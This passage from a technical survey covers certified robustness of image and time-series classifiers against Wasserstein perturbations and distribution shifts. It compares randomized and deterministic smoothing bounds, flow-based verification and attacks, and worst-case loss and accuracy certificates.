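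The new, tight formula needs no further training or votes, so anyone can apply it to the published results. The best median radius on MNIST is a ρ2 of 0.0132, which corresponds to a vote share of about 99.5%. The new formula gives a radius of 0.0230 for the same votes. The best CIFAR-10 median rises from 0.000223 to 0.000378. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, which used to certify a ρ2 of 2.03σ, now certifies 3.71σ.

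### Gaussian and uniform noise on the links

Yang and colleagues proved a formula for the certified l1 radius when the noise on each coordinate is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution with a log-concave density. The radius is the value that the noise on one coordinate stays below with probability p. In the worst case, the attacker puts the whole change on one coordinate, and the classifier switches its answer exactly when the noise there exceeds that value.

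For flows, each coordinate is a link between adjacent pixels. The table gives the resulting radii, where σ is always the standard deviation of the noise on a link.

| Noise on each link | Radius, L1 ground distance | p = 0.75 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | L2 ground distance, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 2019 bound | (σ/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.39σ | 0.78σ | 1.62σ | 1.15σ |
| Laplace, tight bound | (σ/√2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))) | 0.49σ | 1.14σ | 2.77σ | 1.96σ |
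| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p) | 0.67σ | 1.28σ | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Uniform | 2√3σ(p − ½) | 0.87σ | 1.39σ | 1.70σ | 1.20σ |

Levine and Feizi published and tested only the 2019 Laplace bound for flows. The other radii are derivations that combine their lemma with general theorems about l1 or l2 changes. Yang and colleagues added noise to pixels in their experiments, rather than to flows.

Gaussian noise has the same radius for both ground distances because the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues depends on the l2 norm of the flow. A mass m that moves a pixels across and b pixels down crosses a + b links, so the l2 norm of its flow is m√(a + b). This is at most m√(a² + b²), the mass times the straight-line distance, because a and b are whole numbers. Adding up the moves gives the same bound for a whole transport plan. The Gaussian radius therefore applies directly to L2 ground distance, while the Laplace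 and uniform radii have to be divided by √2.

For L1 ground distance, sending part of the mass along a detour increases the Gaussian radius further. Different routes can produce the same image, so the proof can use the flow with the smallest l2 norm. To move one unit between adjacent pixels, three quarters can cross their shared link while one quarter goes around the other three sides of a 2×2 square. The l2 norm falls from 1 to √(9/16 + 3/16), or about 0.87, which raises the radius by 15%. At a 99% vote share, the radius becomes 2.69σ, almost as large as the tight Laplace radius.

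These comparisons assume equal vote shares. That may be roughly right for Laplace and Gaussian noise, because broad image features sum the noise from many links, and such sums look Gaussian whatever the distribution of the noise on each link. If Gaussian noise left the 2019 vote shares unchanged, the best MNIST median would rise from 0.0230 to 0.0257. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, which would require changing only the noise generator and the radius formula.

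With uniform noise, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.73σ for L1 ground distance, so a large radius requires a lot of noise. But a moderate majority is enough to certify much of that maximum. When Yang and colleagues added noise to pixels, they certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an l1 radius of 2 with uniform noise, compared with 16% with Laplace noise. On ImageNet the figures were 42% and 26%. Uniform noise may not have the same advantage when added to the flow, because each pixel sums the noise from up to four links.

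### Removing the randomness

A certificate computed from a sampled vote has a small probability of being wrong. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) removed this uncertainty for pixel values by replacing additive noise with what they call splitting noise.

For each pixel, the method draws a splitting point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half in the simplest version. If s is below 1, the method cuts the range from black (0) to white (1) at s and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. A pixel with value 0.6 becomes 0.65 if s is 0.3, and 0.4 if s is 0.8. If s is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value.

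Two values that differ by d give different results only if the splitting point falls between them, which has probability d/(2λ). For two images, the probability that any pixel's result differs is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the l1 distance between the images divided by 2λ, so no label's share can change by more than that. If the top two shares differ by g, the certified radius is λg.

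The sum bounds the probability even when the splitting points depend on one another, so one random number can set all of them, each with its own fixed offset. For an 8-bit image, there are only 2λ × 255 distinct choices for that number, so the classifier can try every one and compute the vote shares exactly. At the largest noise level tested on CIFAR-10, this takes 3,091 runs of the network, compared with 100,000 samples for the uniform method. The average time per image fell from 13.44 seconds to 0.41.

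The method must be modified before it applies to the flows of a two-dimensional image. Additive noise works even though many flows produce the same image, but splitting noise depends on the actual value on each link, so the classifier must first assign one flow to each image. The certificate then holds only if any two images within Wasserstein distance ρ are assigned flows within l1 distance ρ.

No rule for choosing flows can always keep the change in flow within the Wasserstein distance between two images. If all the mass starts on one pixel of a 2×2 square and moves around the square one pixel at a time, each move has a Wasserstein distance of 1. The chosen flow may then change by at most 1 per move, which is possible only by adding one unit on the link just crossed. After four moves the image is back where it started, but the flow has gained a full circulation around the square, so the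 rule would have to assign two different flows to the same image.

If the rule stretches distances by a known factor, dividing the radius by that factor still gives a valid but weaker certificate. The best possible factor on a 2×2 image is 1.5. A poorly chosen rule can have a much larger factor. For example, if a rule routes all mass along a single winding path through a 28×28 image, moving mass down by one pixel can change the flow on 55 links.

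Additive noise does not work either if the noise for every pixel comes from one random number. Levine and Feizi give a two-pixel counterexample in which both pixels receive the same uniform noise and the classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. This is always true for the image (0.8, 0.2) and never true for (0.6, 0.4), so the vote changes from 100% to 0% over an l1 distance of 0.4. If the noise were drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution, the vote could change by at most 40 percentage points.

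### What pixel certificates already guarantee

An l1 certificate for pixels also implies a Wasserstein certificate. For an image whose pixel values sum to T, an l1 radius of r guarantees a Wasserstein radius of r/(2T) under either ground distance. Levine and Feizi found this method inferior on MNIST in 2019, but l1 certificates have improved considerably since.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method classifies correctly and certifies at a given pixelwise l1 radius. The figures for uniform and splitting noise are the best over several noise levels and training methods.

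| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, original bound | 55.7 | 33.2 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| Laplace noise, tight bound | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Uniform noise | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| Splitting noise, deterministic | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (2026) | 84.3 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 76.1 |

If an image's 3,072 colour values average 0.5, then T is 1,536 and an l1 radius of 1 guarantees a Wasserstein radius of 0.00033. The deterministic method certifies 63% of images at that radius with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy is 78%. The 2019 flow-based classifier with the same accuracy had a median radius of 0.000223, or 0.000378 with the tight bound. At about 68% accuracy, the deterministic method certifies just over half of images at 0.00065, more than twice what flow noise achieves at similar accuracy, even with the tight bound.

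So on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the flow has no clear advantage over the best pixel methods. The comparison is approximate, because the two groups of results used different networks and training, and the conversion varies with each image's brightness. Still, it suggests that deterministic pixel smoothing is the first method to try for a Wasserstein certificate on colour photographs. The same conversion also gives a certificate for ImageNet, where Yang and colleagues certified 51% of images at an l1 radius of 1.5. For a photograph of average brightness, this is a Wasserstein radius of only 0.00001, a hundredth of the budget at which attacks fool most undefended ImageNet models.

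*Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) reports significantly larger l1 certificates from formulas that use the pixel range. Ordinary smoothing also guards against images with pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which a system could reject. The paper's formulas would improve the converted certificates but do not apply directly to flow noise, because the range limits each pixel separately, while the limit on one link's flow depends on the flow on neighbouring links.

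The very high figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network by a linear function near the image, works out how noise spreads through that function, and fits a probability distribution to the result. This can give a vote share far closer to 100% than any practical sample could confirm, and the Laplace formula converts such shares into large radii. The jump from 7% to 76% at a radius of 3 therefore depends heavily on how accurate the approximation is for rare, extreme noise, where a local linear approximation is usually least accurate.

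### Verifying the network without noise

Wegel and colleagues certify the original classifier instead of a smoothed one. They put the flow map in front of the network as an extra linear layer, so the network takes a flow as its input. An existing verifier for l1 changes can then search for a flow that changes the classification.

The extra layer merges with the first layer of the network. If that layer computes W₁x + b₁, and A is the matrix that turns flows into pixel changes, the new first layer is

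W₁A · δ + (W₁R + b₁),

where R is a fixed reference image. The later layers stay the same. If the verifier proves that no flow within l1 distance ρ of the image's own flow changes the answer, no image within Wasserstein distance ρ does either, for L1 ground distance. Any flow that produces the image can serve as the centre.

This avoids the problem that made pixel intervals useless for Wasserstein attacks. In the new first layer, moving one unit of mass across a link changes a neuron's input by the difference between the neuron's weights for the two linked pixels. Because all links share one budget of ρ, an attack can change that input by at most ρ times the largest such difference.

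The l1 ball still contains flows that no attacker could use because they would leave a pixel with negative mass. Wegel and colleagues exclude them by requiring every entry of R + Aδ to be at least 0. The allowed flows then form a convex polytope, a region bounded by flat faces.

The three-pixel row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) shows the difference. Suppose a linear classifier's prediction stays the same while x₁ − 2x₃ + 0.7 is positive. The value starts at 0.8. Moving mass from the second pixel to the third lowers it fastest, by 2 per unit, so the l1 ball gives a radius of 0.8/2 = 0.4. But the second pixel holds only 0.3. The smallest valid attack moves all of that and then sends 0.067 from the first pixel to the third, for a total distance of 0.433. In an MNIST example with a linear classifier, Wegel and colleagues found that excluding impossible flows enlarged the certificate about 1.6 times.

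A certification method is complete if it always finds a proof when one exists, and therefore returns the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. This framework is complete only when it combines the polytope with a complete verifier. On the l1 ball, even a complete verifier may stop early at an impossible flow, and an incomplete verifier may fail to find a proof that exists on either set.

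Even the complete version omits the upper limit on pixel brightness, which is also linear and so can be added to the polytope. An L2 ground distance would require the full transport plan as the input, which is far larger.

The published experiments are small. Wegel and colleagues used FROWN, an incomplete verifier, on a three-layer fully connected network and 100 MNIST images, and reported no results from a complete verifier. They warn that methods like FROWN scale very badly with depth, a limitation that smoothing doesn't have.

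They report certified radii about four times as large as those of a 2019 smoothed classifier whose base classifier had a similar accuracy of around 98%. That description fits the MNIST model with σ = 0.005, which had a median radius of 0.0101. The tight Laplace bound raises that radius to 0.0186, which would reduce the advantage to roughly a factor of two. If they also compared an L1 radius with an L2 one, the true advantage is even smaller.

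Wegel and colleagues also tried six reference images: two random ones, two with all the mass on one pixel, and two digits. The average certificate hardly changed, but results for individual images differed considerably, so they recommend trying several references and keeping the largest radius. In exact arithmetic the reference should make no difference, because a flow change v turns the image x into x + Av whichever reference describes x. The differences must therefore come from how the verifier searches, scales or rounds its inputs. Keeping the largest radius is safe only if each result is a valid proof, and if rounding errors cause the variation, the largest radius is the most likely to be wrong.

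### Attacking through the flow

The flow-based attack of Wegel and colleagues uses the same extra layer. It uses the gradient with respect to the flow to lower the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score of any other label. It then projects the result onto the flows that are within budget and leave no pixel negative. This projection is a linear program small enough for standard solvers.

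The attack is much faster than the 2019 attack but needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large. That figure is only a rough guide. The attack measures distance by the flow it found, and a shorter flow may lead to the same image, so the true distance may be smaller. The two attacks also use different ground distances, which alone can change the result by a factor of up to √2. Wegel and colleagues say they have not evaluated their attack thoroughly.

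### Signals in one dimension

A time series, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), is a row of samples, so its flow is unique and the Wasserstein distance can be computed from running totals. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) uses this to attack ECG classifiers, including one that separates normal heartbeats from heart attacks.

A voltage trace has negative values and no fixed total, so it has to be converted into mass before the distance makes sense. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they did this. They mention perturbations at Wasserstein distance 0.01 that change a sample by as much as 0.2, but under their formula no sample can change by more than the distance itself. They must therefore have computed the distance on signals that had been divided by at least 20.

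The conversion affects every budget and radius. One option is to add a fixed constant that makes all samples positive and then divide by the total. If the 96 samples average 1 after the shift, moving a spike of height 3 by one step gives a distance of 3/96, or about 0.03. If a larger constant raises the average to 10, the same movement gives a distance of about 0.003. Another option is to treat the positive and negative parts as separate channels, which avoids the arbitrary constant but prevents mass from moving between the two parts.

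The attack must also preserve the total, and the published algorithm has no step for this. If the totals differ, the running-total formula still returns a number, but it depends on where the change occurs. Adding 0.01 to the last of 96 samples gives 0.01, while adding it to the first gives 0.96 because it raises all 96 running totals.

After each gradient step, the attack projects the signal twice. It first clips each sample's change to a chosen l∞ limit. It then follows the gradient of the Wasserstein distance until the signal is within budget. This second step ends at a point inside the ball that may not be the closest one. The l∞ step gives it a better starting point, and Wang and colleagues found that the combination generally succeeded more often than the Wasserstein step alone.

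The attack changed the predicted label for up to 100% of signals on ECG5000 (which has five classes), 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. On the last two sets, the success rate fell when either limit was raised too far. A larger limit only gives an attacker more options, so the search must have missed attacks that were available, and the classifiers are probably more vulnerable than these figures indicate.

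Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually succeeded more often than an ordinary l∞ attack. They set the l∞ limit to the largest change found in any of their Wasserstein examples, so all of those examples were also within the l∞ limit. A perfect l∞ search would therefore have succeeded at least as often. The result reflects how well the two searches worked and does not show that Wasserstein perturbations are more harmful.

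In one dimension, an attack can search better by working on running totals instead of samples. The Wasserstein ball then becomes an ordinary l1 ball, and the attack can project onto it just by sorting the changes by size. The samples stay non-negative as long as the running totals never decrease.

Wang and colleagues tried Wasserstein smoothing with the 2019 bound as a defence. With σ = 0.1, it recovered the correct label for some signals after small attacks, but the gain shrank as the attacks grew and levelled off beyond a distance of about 0.06. In the less restricted attack setting, with an l∞ limit of 0.2, smoothing helped very little at any distance. The attacks had targeted the unsmoothed networks, so an attack designed for the smoothed ones might shrink the gain further.

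The noise level may explain much of this. In a signal of 96 samples scaled to sum to 1, the average sample is about 0.01. Flow noise with σ = 0.1 gives each interior sample a standard deviation of 0.14, about 14 times that average. Levine and Feizi trained their image classifiers on noisy inputs, but Wang and colleagues do not mention such training, and a network trained without it is unlikely to classify such noisy signals accurately.

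Their certified results are also less well supported than they look. With σ = 0.01, they report certified accuracy of up to 100% for radii below 0.01, and a curve that stops falling beyond 0.1. But they averaged only 100 noisy copies per signal. Even if all 100 agree, the vote share is at least 97% with 95% confidence, which supports a radius of at most 0.012 under the 2019 bound and 0.020 under the tight one. A radius of 0.1 would require fewer than one dissenting copy in a trillion. The curve would flatten like this if the calculation treated a unanimous sample as a true vote share of 100%.

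Deterministic smoothing would avoid this problem, and it is possible in one dimension. If the reference signal has all its mass in the first sample, the flow on each link is 1 minus the running total, which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the signal consists of 10,000 equal units of mass, so every running total is a multiple of 1/10,000. With λ = 0.05, the classifier needs 1,000 runs to compute its vote shares exactly, and a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.05. This combination is derived here from the theorems of Levine and Feizi. They tested splitting noise on images, so it is unknown how accurate an ECG classifier would remain under such noise.

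## Certifying against shifts of the data distribution

When Wasserstein distance measures the shift of a whole dataset, the mass that moves is probability over labelled images. A certificate against such shifts bounds a classifier's average accuracy or loss on the shifted data, but guarantees nothing about individual predictions.

### A budget shared by all the images

Moving 10% of the test images by a distance of 1 and moving every image by 0.1 both give a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 on that distance allows either shift. A limit of 0.1 on each image would allow only the second. The tester chooses how to measure the distance between two images, for instance by the l2 norm of the difference in their pixel values. Most of this work makes the distance between examples with different labels infinite, so a shift can alter the images but not their correct labels.

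An attacker limited only in the average distance it moves images can concentrate on those closest to being misclassified. Suppose a classifier gets ten test images right, and the distance to the nearest input it would get wrong is 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for four of them and at least 1 for the other six. With a limit of 0.1 per image, the attacker can get only the first image misclassified, and accuracy falls to 90%. With an average limit of 0.1, the distances can add up to 1 across the ten images. Getting the images at 0.05, 0.2 and one of those at 0.5 misclassified uses 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is enough to move half of the probability of the other image at 0.5, so accuracy falls to 65%.

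*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* measures this difference on a CIFAR-10 network, using l∞ distance and a budget of 8/255. The strongest attacks tested cut accuracy from 84.6% to 55.5% when the budget limited the change to each image separately, to 25.2% when it limited the root-mean-square change across images, and to 12.9% when it limited the mean change.

### Bounding the worst-case loss with a price on movement

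Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the average loss over every distribution within a Wasserstein ball. Let P₀ be the original distribution, c(z, z₀) the cost of changing example z₀ into z, and ρ the budget for the average cost. (In earlier sections ρ was a certified radius for one image.) They usually take c to be the squared l2 distance. Their dual form is

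maximum over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average of ℓ(z) = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average over z₀ of φ_γ(z₀) ],

where φ_γ(z₀) = maximum over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) ].

The number γ is the penalty per unit of movement. For each original example, φ_γ is the largest value of the loss ℓ minus the penalty that an attacker can achieve by moving the example. Any γ gives a valid upper bound, because an attacker who stays within the budget ρ incurs an average penalty of at most γρ, so the average loss is at most γρ plus the average φ_γ.

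In the ten-image example, suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, the cost is the distance itself, and γ = 2. The image at 0.05 contributes 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, and the image at 0.2 contributes 0.6. The others contribute nothing because the penalty for moving them far enough to be misclassified is at least as large as the gain in loss. The average over the ten images is 0.15, and adding γρ = 0.2 gives 0.35, which equals the worst-case error found above.

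The dual form replaces a search over all distributions with a separate problem for each image. Sinha and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general for networks with ReLU units. They therefore require a smooth loss, whose gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L times the distance moved. If γ is larger than L, the subtracted penalty curves down more sharply than the loss can curve up, so the objective has a single peak, which ordinary gradient ascent finds. To get a smooth loss, they replace ReLUs with ELUs, which are similar but have no sharp corner.

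A large penalty for moving away from the original image keeps the attacker close to it, so the method certifies only small to moderate shifts. With a smaller penalty, the search may stop at a local maximum below the global one. The computed value can then be smaller than the true worst case, which would make it invalid as a certificate.

Training a network to minimise the average φ_γ took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, the network kept a test accuracy of at least 99%. The chosen γ gave a single peak for only 98% of the training images, so even this experiment did not fully meet the condition.

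A guarantee for the whole population, not just the images at hand, needs an extra error term. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of training images but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues warn that it may make the bound too large for security-critical use. Their plots omit it, so the close match they show is between the measured worst-case loss and an estimate of the certificate. A tester can avoid the term by applying the dual form directly to a set of test images, but the result then covers only shifts of that set.

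A bound on loss is also a weak guarantee of accuracy. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that, under cross-entropy, a classifier with no errors anywhere in the ball can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is wrong almost all the time. With ten classes, a barely correct answer can have a loss of nearly ln 10, or 2.30, while a wrong answer can have a loss as low as ln 2, or 0.69. Because every mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, dividing a certified bound on the average loss by 0.69 gives a certified bound on the error rate. A loss bound of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 29%, and a loss bound above 0.69 guarantees nothing about accuracy.

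### Certifying average accuracy by smoothing

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) certifies accuracy directly and makes no assumption about the network. Its classifier adds noise to the input once and returns the base classifier's answer, without taking a vote. The function h̄(x, y) denotes the probability that this answer is the correct label y.

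The certificate depends on how quickly the noisy copies of two images become distinguishable as the images move apart. Total variation measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set. Suppose that for images at distance d it is at most ψ(d), where ψ is an increasing, concave function, meaning one whose slope never rises. Then for every shifted distribution D̃ within Wasserstein distance ε of the original distribution D,

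| average of h̄ over D − average of h̄ over D̃ | ≤ ψ(ε).

The proof has three steps.

1. Take the cheapest transport plan between D and D̃, which mathematicians call the optimal coupling. It pairs original examples with shifted ones at an average distance of at most ε. The two examples in a pair have the same label, because changing a label has infinite cost.
2. Within a pair at distance d, the set of inputs that the base classifier labels correctly is the same for both images. Its probability differs by at most the total variation, so h̄ differs by at most ψ(d).
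3. Average over all pairs. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise on the pixels and l2 distance, ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 0.5, moving every image by 0.1 can lower average accuracy by at most 8.0 percentage points. Moving 10% of the images by 1 can lower their accuracy by at most 68.3 points, or 6.8 points on the overall average. Both shifts have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, so the 8.0-point bound applies to both.

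The same argument works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a predicted region and the true one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as a way to certify the average of a bounded function when an attack shifts the distribution.

To compute the certificate, a tester draws labelled images, makes one noisy copy of each, counts how many copies the model classifies correctly, finds a lower confidence bound on accuracy and subtracts ψ(ε). Kumar and colleagues certified a whole model this way in about 25 seconds, with 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence. Per-input smoothing needs a similar number of noisy copies to certify one image. The procedure does not search for a worst case, so a weak search cannot invalidate the certificate.

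CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 draws must reuse images with fresh noise. Strictly, the confidence bound therefore applies only to the test set, not to the population it came from. Using 10,000 independent images instead would lower a certified accuracy of about 87% by roughly 0.7 points.

The tester must also supply ε. The theorem covers every shift up to that size but does not help predict how far future data will shift.

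### Results for colour, hue, brightness and attacks

Kumar and colleagues measure natural shifts by the settings of a transformation instead of by pixel values. For a colour shift, the settings θ are three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Each channel is multiplied by 2 to the power of its number, and the image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. Raising one number by 1 doubles that colour relative to the others. The distance between an image and its recoloured version is the l2 norm of θ, and the noise is a random colour shift. As with certificates for shifts of position, the proof requires that two transformations in a row equal a single transformation whose settings are the sum of theirs.

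The table gives the largest possible loss of accuracy under their formulas for ψ, in percentage points below the accuracy on randomised original images. The first four rows use their settings, and the last is an illustration with σ = 0.5. The units of ε differ between rows.

| Shift | Randomisation | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian noise on θ, σ = 10 | 4.0 | 19.7 |
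| Colour | one channel chosen at random | 0 | 0 |
| Hue | random rotation through the full circle | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | uniform noise, width 12 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| l2 change to the pixels | Gaussian noise on pixels, σ = 0.5 | 68.3 | 100 |

ψ is 0 when the noise removes the information that the shift would change. A hue shift rotates every colour around the colour wheel. After a random rotation through the full circle, an image and its hue-shifted version have identical distributions of noisy copies, so ψ is 0. The best CIFAR-10 model had a certified accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, keeping one random colour channel and blanking the other two also makes ψ 0, and the certified accuracy was 87.1%.

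Gaussian colour noise with σ = 10 does nearly the same thing. The largest of the three random exponents exceeds the next by about 8.5 on average, which scales one channel about 350 times as much as the next. An 8-bit image has 256 levels, so usually only one channel reaches the classifier. The classifier's accuracy before subtracting ψ is therefore probably also close to 87%.

For small shifts, certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network and fairly close to that of a network trained with the same kind of noise. The measured accuracies came from random shifts, and a worst-case shift could have lowered them further. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, followed a similar pattern.

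These certificates cover only exact recolourings, because the distance between an image and anything but a recoloured version of it is infinite. If even 1% of the shifted images also contain a little sensor noise, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

The same theorem covers deliberate attacks, with ε equal to the average l2 size of the changes. Kumar and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network by finding a small successful change for each image and skipping the images that needed the largest changes. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack. The comparison shows that the certificate is useful, though the attacked network had no defence.

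The theorem also applies in reverse, to "unlearnable" datasets. The publisher of such a dataset alters its pictures so that a classifier trained on them does well on similarly altered pictures but badly on clean ones. If no picture changes by more than ε, a smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean pictures is at least its accuracy on fresh altered ones minus ψ(ε). In CIFAR-10 tests with smoothing noise of σ = 0.4, the two accuracies stayed close, but the noise lowered both substantially.

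### The worst-case loss of a smoothed classifier

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, combine smoothing with Sinha's dual form. They bound the worst-case average loss on noisy inputs, using

φ_γ(x₀) = maximum over x of the average over noise z of [ ℓ(x + z) − γ·c(x + z, x₀) ].

Unlike a per-input certificate, the loss compares each answer with the correct label. The noise also smooths the loss, so the network can keep its ReLUs. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gradient of the smoothed loss changes by at most 2M/σ² times the distance the input moves.

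That limit is too loose to cover their experiments. With σ = 0.1 and squared l2 distance, it guarantees a single peak only for γ above 100M, but they used values between 0.25 and 5. The true loss may be much smoother than the limit suggests, but the search for the worst x is not guaranteed to succeed at those values of γ.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues also claim that smoothing lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof limits the distance between the original data and the attacked data with noise added, so the noise uses up part of the attacker's budget. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 30.7 to the squared distance. The attacker can use the whole budget against an unsmoothed classifier, but only what remains after the noise against a smoothed one. The proof therefore does not show that smoothing helps against equally strong attackers. Their experiments evidently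 don't count the noise toward the budget, since a typical budget is an l2 distance of 0.92, which is 0.85 when squared and well below 30.7.

Their training method kept 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack at that distance, compared with 50.4% for the next best method. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.4%. The comparison covers only one attack and does not certify robustness. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because another of their tables, apparently for the same noise and training settings, gives 39% at a distance of 1 where the main comparison gives 65%.

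### Recent bounds, and shifts that change the labels

Two papers have improved the theory of worst-case loss. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves bounds that hold on new data without assuming a limit on how fast the loss changes. Its theorem also implies that robustness to a given budget on test data typically requires training with a larger one. *Concave Certificates* (2026) offers a geometric framework for distributionally robust risk. Neither seems to update the accuracy certificates of Kumar and colleagues for newer models.

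Many real shifts change how common each label is, or which label is right for a given input. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when they are confident, reports that out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test data in CLINC, a benchmark of user requests. If changing a label has infinite cost, every transport plan between the two datasets has infinite cost, so the certificates above do not apply.

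When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the share of correct answers under an unchanged policy fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not, because it had no sign of the change to work from. At 5% severity, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% by roughly halving the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering requests.

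### Choosing between an average and a per-input guarantee

An average guarantee suits an operator who needs to know how many mistakes to expect when lighting changes or when an attacker spreads effort over many inputs. It is of little use when a single mistake does serious harm, as with a face scanner on a locked door. A certified accuracy loss of 5 percentage points could fall entirely on a class that makes up 5% of the data, so that the classifier gets every image in that class wrong.

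An average certificate also covers attackers with the same limit on each input, since the average change cannot exceed the largest one. Conversely, a per-input certificate gives a guarantee against attackers with a limit on the average change. Suppose a per-input method certifies the correct label for 80% of test images at a radius of 1. An attacker limited to an average change of 0.1 must change a certified image by at least 1 to break it, so the certified images it breaks make up at most 10% of the test set, and accuracy stays at 70% or more.

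The two uses of Wasserstein distance can be combined by measuring the distance between two images as the cost of moving mass within the picture, and adding Laplace noise to the flow between neighbouring pixels. For L1 ground distance, the overlap between the two sets of noisy copies gives ψ(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/(√2σ)). This formula is derived here, and nobody seems to have tested such a certificate. The MNIST base classifier of 2019 got 94.95% of noisy digits right at σ = 0.01. Ignoring sampling error, its certified average accuracy would be 65% if an attacker moved mass by an average distance of 0.005 per image, and 44% at 0.01.
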